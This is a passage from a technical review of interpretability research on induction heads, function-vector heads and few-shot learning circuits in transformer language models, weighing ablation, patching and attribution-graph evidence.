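The average induction score was between 0.26 and 0.54, depending on the model, and most heads within a model had similar scores. If these are averages of I over all heads, a typical head in the base Mistral model gives about half of its attention to a single position among more than a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a few specialised induction heads. The ranking evidently picks out heads that matter for the task, but a high score in these models may not distinguish induction heads from other heads.

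Bajaj and colleagues found that removing heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number across the whole model. The behaviour therefore seems to depend on heads at many depths. Some could be finding matches, while others follow predictions made by earlier heads. An experimenter could separate these roles by patching the connections from candidate previous-token heads into the keys of the high-scoring heads, then checking whether the high-scoring heads shift their attention to the position indicated by the patched previous-token information.

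## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Bajaj and colleagues found that removing heads with high induction scores makes language models worse at continuing repeated lists. In-context learning is a much broader ability. A model predicts the next word better late in a long document than near the start, and it can often do a task after seeing a few worked examples. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might explain most in-context learning in large models. They hypothesized that, besides copying literally, these heads can use an earlier pair of tokens that only resembles the current one, such as the same two words in another language.

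### Two claims and two measures

The proposal combines the modest claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning with the much stronger claim that they account for most of it. An experiment can support the first claim without settling the second.

Researchers also measure in-context learning in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is the share of tasks a model gets right after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The alternative is to measure how much the model's loss falls as the text goes on, where the loss at a token is the negative log-probability the model gave it. Olsson and colleagues used the second measure, averaged over many texts:

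gain = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson et al. preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledge it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. Choosing other positions made little difference to their results.

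Because the gain is a difference between two losses, it can rise even when the model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, so the gain is 0.4. If damage to the model raises these losses to 3.5 and 2.9, the gain rises to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues found that removing heads other than induction heads usually had this effect. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context, so the context makes a bigger difference when damage removes that knowledge.

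The gain between tokens 50 and 500 was also nearly the same in every fully trained model with more than one layer, from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Explaining the later gain would therefore not explain why large models predict better than small ones.

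### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, each trained once. The models included small ones of one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and six larger ones of 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved snapshots of each model during training and measured the gain and the heads' prefix-matching scores in each snapshot.

In models with more than one layer, the gain from context rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed level. This happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the otherwise smooth training loss curve showed a small bump. Olsson and colleagues called this transition a phase change. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and never gained much from context.

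The model's individual predictions changed in ways that suggest induction. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name the text repeats. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Many changes could make a model better at repeated text, but copying would produce this particular mistake. This is only one passage, which the researchers offer as an illustration.

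They also looked for outside causes of the phase change. It occurred in the same way when they trained small models only on books, and a scheduled change in weight decay came too late to explain it. The learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change in the small models, but the researchers did not think this caused it.

Induction heads form during the same phase change as most of the gain in in-context learning, but this timing is weak evidence that they cause the gain. The phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then appear together with other useful combinations, which would account for some of the gain. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final gain forms during the phase change, but this figure includes the effect of everything else that forms at the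 same time.

The gain stays level after the phase change, which is also hard to interpret. The model keeps getting better at predicting token 50, so maintaining a gain of 0.4 nats probably becomes harder and may require new mechanisms. The case for induction heads is therefore stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

The timing is also less precise for the larger models. The researchers had 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each larger one, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. For most of the larger models, snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window. Two changes can easily look simultaneous when the snapshots are this far apart.

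### Smeared keys

For stronger evidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the previous position's key into the current one:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and α is a number the head learns during training. The function σ turns α into a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the head works normally, and at lower values its keys also include information about the preceding token. In "The cat sat. The cat", the key at "sat" can then include information about "cat", so a single head can find the match without an earlier layer.

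If induction heads produce the gain, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and a two-layer model with smeared keys might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys did go through the phase change, unlike an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way. The two-layer model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart.

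The one-layer result is also evidence against the alternative explanation, at least for small models. A one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, so learning to do so can't be necessary for the gain. However, smeared keys help with any computation that depends on a token and its predecessor, not just induction. The researchers conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, and that bigger models may also use other mechanisms. They tested smeared keys only in models with one or two layers.

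### Ablations in small models

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from the small models, at many points in training, and remeasured the gain on 10,000 examples. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the gain, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Removing induction heads also reduced the gain from in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but it is less certain how much of the gain the heads account for. Some of it could come from heads and MLPs working together, which makes it hard to judge a head's importance by removing it. Other parts of the model can also compensate for a removed head, an effect called self-repair, which can hide the head's role. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from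 removing the others, and the researchers do not know why.

Olsson and colleagues did not run these ablations on the larger models. They explain that a larger model has more heads to test and each test takes more computation, so the total computation grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much computation.

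### The argument for large models

Without ablations, Olsson and colleagues relied on three less direct arguments to extend their claim to large models. They first showed that induction heads can do more than copy. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.94 for prefix matching on random tokens, also helped with a labelling task. Each line of the prompt contained two words and a number that depended on their categories:

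| Words | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Month and animal | July bird | 0 |
| Month and fruit | June grape | 1 |
| Colour and animal | purple frog | 2 |
| Colour and fruit | blue pear | 3 |

When the model had to predict a label, the head put about 65% of its attention on the right places in earlier lines of the same type. If it had spread its attention evenly over the labels, those places would have received about 25%. Together with the head that matches words across translations, this makes it plausible that induction heads take part in abstract tasks. But the researchers chose these examples, and attention to the right place doesn't show how much the head affects the answer.

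They also argued from the mechanism that induction heads should help more with later tokens, which have more earlier cases to copy from. This supports the view that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in models of any size, but doesn't show how much. The argument is a little stronger for two-layer attention-only models, where the only obvious alternative is a head that copies without matching. One-layer models also have such heads, but don't show the large gain on later tokens.

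The last argument is that large and small models behave similarly. They have similar gains before and after the phase change, and their predictions change along similar paths during training. If small models rely on induction heads, the simplest assumption is that large ones do too.

Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence by model size for two claims, that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For small models with MLPs, they rated it strong and causal for the first claim but medium for the second. For large models, they rated it medium for both claims, based on correlation and, for the first claim, also on the mechanism. They rated the smeared-key evidence weak for large models and classed the resemblance to small models as an analogy.

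A "medium" rating seems generous for the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, which is hardest to establish in large models. The researchers call their overall case preliminary and indirect. They also identify a serious rival explanation. Larger models have room for many other heads that build on earlier ones, and if all of these form during the phase change, the others could together contribute more than induction heads do. Every measurement in the study would look the same in that case.

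### Function-vector heads

Few-shot prompts often ask for an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. After "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", the answer is "small", which the model can't copy from the examples. It has to work out that the task is to give the opposite. Function-vector heads carry a compact description of such a task. Researchers find them with a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output for that task.
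2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt reads "hot → short, tall → cold, big →" and no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step.
4. Measure how far this brings back the right answer. A large recovery gives the head a high function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, but that many of these heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Induction may therefore help a model develop the heads it later uses for few-shot tasks, though the order of development alone doesn't show that the induction stage was necessary.

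In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. Another reached the same depth by duplicating layers during training, and the third ran one block of layers twice on each pass. The researchers ranked the heads by induction score and by function-vector score. To separate the two groups, they removed the top 2% of function-vector heads from the induction ranking and the top 2% of induction heads from the function-vector ranking. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking with averages.

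In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger reduction in the gain between early and late tokens. Induction heads still contributed to few-shot performance, especially in the grown and looped models. The separation is imperfect when many heads are removed, because a head just outside the top 2% of one ranking can still appear in the other.

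Part of the contrast comes from how the gain is defined. Kapl and colleagues also measured how much the loss at each position increased after removing 9% of heads. Beyond the early tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions. The numbers below are invented but follow the same pattern.

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Change in gain |
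|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Here the function-vector heads matter more at both positions, but removing them doesn't change the gain because it raises the loss equally at both. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for later tokens. So a larger effect on the gain means that the induction heads' contribution depends more on how much text came before, not that they contribute more to predicting late tokens.

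In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for late tokens. The way these models were built may explain this, since ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads that formed before any layers were duplicated. The share of in-context learning due to induction heads can therefore differ between models of the same depth trained on the same text.

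The looped model had a larger gain than the ordinary model but predicted worse at every stage of the text, including the end, so the gain needs to be read together with the loss.

### Few-shot tasks that can be solved by copying

Induction heads matter more when the answer is somewhere in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) removed a small share of the heads with the highest induction scores and tested the models on abstract patterns. Sabry and Belz (2025) report in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* that this reduced the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32%. Removing the heads also made the examples less helpful on ordinary language tasks.

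In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect on patterns that simple copying cannot predict. They built sequences by repeating groups of random tokens in an unpredictable order. For example, the groups might be "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the second group but "b" in the third, so a head that attends equally to every token that previously followed "c" cannot predict which comes next. In harder sequences, the groups themselves formed larger repeating groups.

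Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict these sequences from the prompt. Some induction heads in later layers attended to the token that had come next in the right kind of group, while those in earlier layers usually did not distinguish between the groups. One head in a later layer did something similar in ordinary text. When a passage about the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco was followed by "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San", the head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco".

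When the researchers set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance on the synthetic sequences. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but became much less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This is strong evidence that these models need induction heads for this kind of pattern. But every answer had already appeared in the prompt, so the result doesn't extend to tasks like giving the opposite of a word.

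The induction heads also depended on other heads to choose the right group. Saanum and colleagues removed head 13.4, which attends to the previous token, from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Induction head 14.3, in the next layer, still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right group. Evidently head 13.4 supplied information about the wider context, and head 14.3 used something else to find the basic match.

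This makes it harder to decide between induction heads and the rival explanation. Other heads that combine information across layers contribute, but here they do so by directing an induction head's attention. Ablating the induction heads removes the effect of both, so the resulting damage can't be attributed to the induction heads alone.

### Training models to copy more

If induction heads drive in-context learning, strengthening them during training might improve it. Sabry and Belz tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added a list of 20 random tokens, followed by the same list again, to the start of some natural training texts. Half of the texts had these lists at the start of training, and the share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models received lists that repeated in reverse order, or a mixture of forward and reversed repeats. All models of a given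 size, including a baseline trained only on natural text, used the same amount of training computation.

The added lists reliably increased the activity of induction heads, but they did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best of the modified models differed little from the baseline:

| Model size | Natural text only | Best model with added lists |
|---|---|---|
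| 0.13 billion | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 billion | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| 1 billion | 24.2 | 24.3 |

Models of this size can hardly do many of the tasks, so an effect would be hard to detect in scores this low. The researchers also used 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. Among the models with 1 billion parameters, the one trained only on natural text did best on these simpler tasks.

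Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This harmed few-shot performance more than removing random heads, so induction heads contributed. The relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text, even though their induction heads were less active. Sabry and Belz think the lists added to the other models' training data spread induction over more heads, so that each one matters less. A high induction score therefore shows what a head can do on repeated tokens, but not how much the model depends on it.

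This result is compatible with the smeared-key experiment, in which making induction easier increased the gain, if a model needs some induction but gets little benefit from more. An ordinary one-layer model can't form induction heads, so smeared keys gave it an ability it would otherwise lack. The models trained on natural text already had induction heads, and Sabry and Belz only gave them more practice at copying. Sabry and Belz also measured few-shot performance instead of the gain.

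Training on reversed lists had almost no effect on the heads. A head that continued a reversed list would attend to the token before the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the one after it, and scores for this behaviour stayed close to zero at every size. So exposure to a pattern during training isn't enough to produce a head for it.

### What MLPs contribute

Most of these experiments compare attention heads with other attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) also compared them with MLPs in eight small open models, using a synthetic copying task scored by how much the context helped the model. In each model, Saldaña Ulloa zeroed the output of the head with the highest induction score and, separately, the output of the MLP in the same layer. As a control, Saldaña Ulloa removed 24 random heads one at a time. The z-score in the table is the number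 of standard deviations by which the induction head's effect exceeded the random heads' average.

| Model | Loss of score without the head | Loss of score without the MLP | z-score of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.57 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.89 |
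| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.07 |

In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP had an effect of 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head. It is hard to tell from this whether the MLP does more of the in-context learning. The head's effect was less than one standard deviation above that of a random head, so this model seems to be fragile in general. An MLP block is also much larger than a head, and there was no comparison with MLPs in other layers. In Pythia-160M, removing the head had a larger effect than removing the MLP, and the head's effect clearly exceeded that of random heads.

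The head mattered more than the MLP in exactly the three models where the head's effect clearly differed from the control. The small effects in the other models don't show that induction heads are unimportant, because the remaining induction heads may compensate. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction heads play a causal part in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than MLPs.

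The comparison also shows a problem with asking what accounts for "most" of an ability. Suppose the gain requires both an induction head and an MLP that prepares its input. Removing either one reduces the gain to zero, so each seems to account for all of it, and the shares measured by ablation add up to 200%. To show that induction heads account for most of the gain, a researcher would also need evidence that they can produce it with little help from parts outside their circuit.

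### How far each claim holds

The table applies the two claims to each measure and kind of model. "Most" here means only that removing the induction heads destroys most of the ability, because none of these studies tested whether the heads alone were sufficient.

| Measure and models | Do induction heads contribute? | Do they account for most of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, small attention-only models | Yes, from ablation | Yes, almost all of it |
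| Gain, small models with MLPs | Yes, from ablation | Plausible, but interactions with MLPs make the share uncertain |
| Gain, models of about 3 billion parameters | Yes, from ablation | Unknown, although they affect it more than function-vector heads do |
| Gain, models of up to 13 billion parameters | Probably, from timing and mechanism | Not established |
| Few-shot accuracy when the answer is in the prompt | Yes, from ablation in models of up to 9 billion parameters | Yes for synthetic patterns in two Qwen models, otherwise unknown |
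| Few-shot accuracy across general tasks, up to 3 billion parameters | Yes, from ablation | Probably not, since function-vector heads matter more |

The original hypothesis could still be right about the gain in large models, because none of these studies removed the induction heads from a 13-billion-parameter model and measured how much of the gain remained. The later evidence counts more directly against the hypothesis as an explanation of few-shot accuracy. Defenders could reply that a function-vector head that began as an induction head is a more abstract kind of induction head. Researchers could test this by preventing induction heads from forming during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

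## Circuit claims in models with billions of parameters

Wang and colleagues' circuit for "Mary and John" uses 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Newer models have far more heads, and hundreds of them may each contribute a little to the same answer. In a Stanford preprint, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) claim to have traced a simple few-shot task from the examples to the answer in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who trained weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI.) Researchers at Anthropic have instead traced how a large model answers one particular prompt.

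### Few-shot labelling as a lookup

Each prompt in Gao and Gao's experiments lists up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, followed by a new sentence to label. If "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labeled "bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" is labeled "foo", then another complaint should be labeled "bar". Gao and Gao measure success by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

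They propose that the model treats the labels as a lookup table:

1. "Writer" heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the residual stream at the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. "Reader" heads in the upper layers attend to labels with a matching class and copy them.
4. A "gate" signal turns this reading on if any label has occurred more than once.
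5. "Brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label.

The readers resemble induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a token.

To test the lookup, Gao and Gao patched activations between prompts that differ in only one respect. In Qwen3-4B, swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt changed the margin by −7.18 nats. In prompts with six examples, switching one example's sentence to the other class while keeping its label changed the margin by −2.87 nats. They then patched only the keys or only the values at the labels for the eight most selective readers.

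| Change to the prompt | Effect of patching the keys | Effect of patching the values |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Change a sentence's class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The class therefore determines where the readers attend, and the label's identity determines what they copy. In a control, replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. This is good evidence for the lookup. Gao and Gao also reproduced the whole −7.18 by patching keys and values at the labels in every layer, but they point out that this would work in any transformer, because the prompts are identical everywhere else.

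The evidence for particular writer heads is weaker. The twenty strongest writers together accounted for 64% to 92% of the effect, but none accounted for more than 5%. Removing six named writers did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers. In a word-parity task the model couldn't learn, the researchers supplied the missing class signal by hand, both at the matching labels and at the end of the prompt. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later heads can use such a signal when it is present.

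For the new sentence, patching heads 22.10 and 23.26 in Qwen from a prompt with a query of the other class produced 40% of the effect of changing the query itself. Patching random pairs of heads produced less than 4%.

### The gate, the readers and the brakes

A head's attention must sum to one, so a reader that finds no match still has to attend somewhere. Readers usually fall back on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose a prompt has N labels, of which n match the class of the new sentence. Let L be the score of a matching label relative to a non-matching one, and S the combined weight of all other positions, including the sink. The share of attention that goes to matching labels is then

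m = n eᴸ / (n eᴸ + (N − n) + S)

For example, suppose two of four labels match and each has four times the weight of a non-matching label. If S is 40, the matching labels get 8/50, or 16%, of the attention. If S falls to 6, they get 8/16, or 50%, even though the match is no stronger.

Gao and Gao argue that the gate works by reducing S. They found a direction in the residual stream at the end of the prompt that separates prompts with repeated labels from prompts without them. Adding this direction to prompts without repeats lowered the sink's score relative to that of the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. Adding a random direction of the same size changed this relative score by at most 0.2.

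The origin of the gate signal is less clear. Gao and Gao trace it to 16 duplicate-token heads in the early layers. On prompts with repeated labels, removing these heads lowered the signal from +18.3 to −0.3, while removing random heads hardly changed it. But in a later experiment on fresh prompts, the same removal lowered it only from +18 to +13. On prompts without repeated labels, the 16 heads with the highest induction scores affect the signal more than the duplicate-token heads do. Removing them raised it from −20.9 to −7.4, while removing the duplicate-token heads raised it only to −19.1.

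Experiments with tiny transformers suggest why a model might develop a gate. When copying the matching label gave the right answer in every training prompt, none of six training runs produced a gate signal. When copying worked only in prompts with repeated labels, all four runs that learned the task produced one. Raising or lowering the signal changed the answers, but in no run did it change them fully in both directions.

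The experiments on reader and brake heads have the clearest controls. On prompts not used to select the heads, removing 20 reader heads from Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 brake heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Without the brake heads, the model favoured whichever label came last.

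Gao and Gao also tested the connections between components. When they replaced the outputs of the 20 readers with those from a prompt where one example had changed class, they got 60% of the effect of using that whole prompt. Repeating this with the inputs of the late layers held fixed showed that between a quarter and a third of the readers' effect went through late attention heads, about 40% through late MLPs, and the rest directly to the logits. The gate's connection to the readers is weaker. Removing the gate direction from the readers' queries cancelled only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the margin, so most of that effect may take other routes.

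### Keeping only the named heads

To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept a set of named heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the end of the prompt with their outputs on another prompt with the same labels. They began with 67 heads, added 12 after a search for missing ones, and later added 110 more. The table shows the results for Qwen with two pairs of labels. The match score, calculated here from their figures, is 1 minus the ratio of the gap's size to the full model's margin, so 1 is a perfect match.

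| Heads kept | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Match | Margin, "zorp" and "quil" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (full model) | 0.55 | 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | −0.62 | 2.40 | −0.11 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both pairs of labels, but these figures give 49% for "foo" and "bar". They treat the result for 189 heads as a success because its margins are 0.89 and 1.26 nats above the full model's, while the margins for random heads are 0.64 and 0.98 nats below the full model's.

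The larger set can clearly do the task, but it doesn't match the model. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness by the size of the gap, in either direction. By that measure, the 189 heads match the full model less closely than the 79 do, and less closely than even the random heads. The overshoot also shows that the circuit leaves out something that matters. On balance, the omitted late heads weaken the answer, so removing them makes it stronger than normal.

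Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, patch heads in Pythia-410M and use a score of this form, which penalizes both overshooting and undershooting. They caution that patching heads inside a running model doesn't prove that those heads could produce the effect alone.

Some of Gao and Gao's other results are closer to the full model. In Llama-3.2-3B, an enlarged circuit of 163 heads came within 0.03 nats of the full model for "foo" and "bar", though it overshot by 0.75 for "zorp" and "quil". They also tested labels with a relevant meaning, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped them so that sentences about animals were labeled "food". Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum, about 2.9, is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5,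 is the part that follows the meaning of the words. With only the 189 heads kept, the part that follows the examples was 0.16 nats below normal. When the researchers inserted average outputs instead, it was 0.97 nats above normal.

An earlier version of the test had a more serious problem with its replacement outputs. Gao and Gao took them from the next prompt in their dataset, which often contained the same sentences with different labels. For "foo" and "bar", the next prompt had the same pattern of answers, so the supposedly removed heads were still supplying useful information. The 79-head circuit seemed to exceed the full model by 0.49 nats, but with suitable replacements it fell 0.28 nats short. They corrected the error and describe it in detail, but the error shows how easily this kind of test can give the wrong answer.

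Even a perfect match would support only part of the claim, because the researchers replaced heads only at the end of the prompt. Every head still ran normally at the examples and their labels, where the model builds the lookup table. The writer heads were on the list of heads to keep, but the test would probably give a similar result without them, since they are thought to act at positions where no heads were replaced. The experiment therefore tests how the model reads the table, while the evidence for how it builds the table comes from the patching experiments. The MLPs outside the circuit also matter, since removing them lowered the margin by 1.1 nats with arbitrary labels.

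### Completeness and minimality in a large population

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the layers where the readers and brakes act, because removing the leftover heads there doesn't reduce the margin. They also use "completeness" for the finding that their groups of heads have similar effects on new prompts. Wang and colleagues proposed a different test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares how the two then behave. A circuit that overshoots when intact could behave quite differently from the model after such removals.

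Minimality is hard to show for a circuit whose heads mostly make small contributions that add up. Removing any one reader from Qwen lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats, so no single reader is necessary, even though removing 20 lowers it by 0.74. Wang and colleagues allowed other heads to be removed first, which can reveal that a head matters when its backups are gone. Gao and Gao did not try this, and it would not help much if the contributions simply add up, because each head's contribution would be the same whichever others were missing.

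Whether such a circuit fails minimality also depends on the threshold. The 20 readers contribute about 0.04 nats each on average, or roughly 5% of the normal margin in these prompts. Wang and colleagues accepted a head whose removal changed the logit difference by only 1%. Many readers might pass at such a lenient threshold, but passing would be weak evidence that the list of readers is correct.

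Gao and Gao suggest that the model needs many readers because each is too weak, but weakness can't be the whole explanation. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a total of 1.3 nats from direct contributions requires at least seven heads. Yet when Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers and multiplied the outputs of the other three by four, the margin with "zorp" and "quil" was still 0.46 nats below normal, compared with 0.89 without the amplification. With "foo" and "bar", amplification hardly helped. Multiplying by eight made things worse. The removed readers evidently carry information that the other three lack, so it would be wrong to describe the group as many copies of one weak head.

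### Results that did not carry over

The most surprising difference between the models is that removing the 16 heads with the highest induction scores raised the margin by about one nat in Llama. These heads had been keeping the attention of middle-layer readers on the first token, which made the model less likely to use the examples. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from their induction scores that these heads help with few-shot learning on this task.

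Several other links also differed:

| Link | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few heads identify the new sentence's class | Two heads carry 40% of the effect | Spread over more heads | Spread over many layers |
| Readers act through later layers | Yes, for about two thirds of their effect | Yes, for about two thirds | No sign of this |
| Removing duplicate-token heads affects the margin through the gate | Yes, but the effect is small | Not established | Not established |

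The broad pattern replicated in all three models. Class information affects the answer through the labels' keys, and groups of readers and brakes have opposite effects. Gao and Gao count a link as replicated if its effect has the same direction and is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the control shows little effect. This criterion is reasonable for the proposed algorithm, but it allows a link's strength to differ threefold between models. Gao and Gao also found readers, brakes and a gate in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

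Some of their predictions failed. They fitted the attention formula to prompts with twelve examples and expected a median error below 0.07 on prompts with eighteen, but the error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. The formula predicts that more matching labels will attract more total attention, but the reader heads mostly divided a fixed amount among them. For example, one Qwen head gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine.

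They also predicted that removing the seven heads that contribute most directly in the last layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. They expected training on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, but it did not. The brakes' total effect also did not grow steadily with model size, and was smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion. These failures don't undermine the lookup itself, but they show that the account is not yet enough to predict how strongly its parts will act under new conditions.

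No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments, although Gao and Gao have released their code. Other work supports parts of their account. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that models merge each example with its label and later retrieve the examples most like the query. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traces a different three-stage process for abstract rules in three model families. When a prompt had only one example, patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%.

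*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found paths in Gemma-2 2B that recovered at least 90% of few-shot performance. Different tasks needed different paths, so a circuit found for one task may not generalise to others. In some tasks, information from earlier examples changed how the model represented later ones, which a lookup that stores each example separately would not capture.

### Tracing a single prompt

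Circuits made of heads have a basic problem because one head may do several unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that uses smaller units called features (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). A feature is a learned pattern that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or a sum ending in 5. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features active on one prompt lead to the model's next token.

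To obtain the features, the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using only a few active features at a time. Features in layer k read the residual stream there and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If aₖ is the list of feature activations in layer k, the imitation of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ≤ℓ Dₖ,ℓ aₖ

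where Dₖ,ℓ is a learned matrix that turns the activations into an MLP output. With the largest transcoder replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original model got right without being very confident.

An imitation that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to the model, so researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and its imitation as an error term, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

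Freezing these values makes the interactions between features linear. If feature s has activation a_s and its connection to feature t has weight w_st, then s contributes

a_s × w_st

to the input of t. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5. The sum of all such contributions determines how active t becomes. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only those with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

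For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's publicly released model, has one group of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the features for the 6 in 36. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Adding the 9 to itself would explain the 8, since 9+9=18, but the same explanation failed when they suppressed the 9 instead. The model answered 91, whereas 6+6=12 would have given 92.

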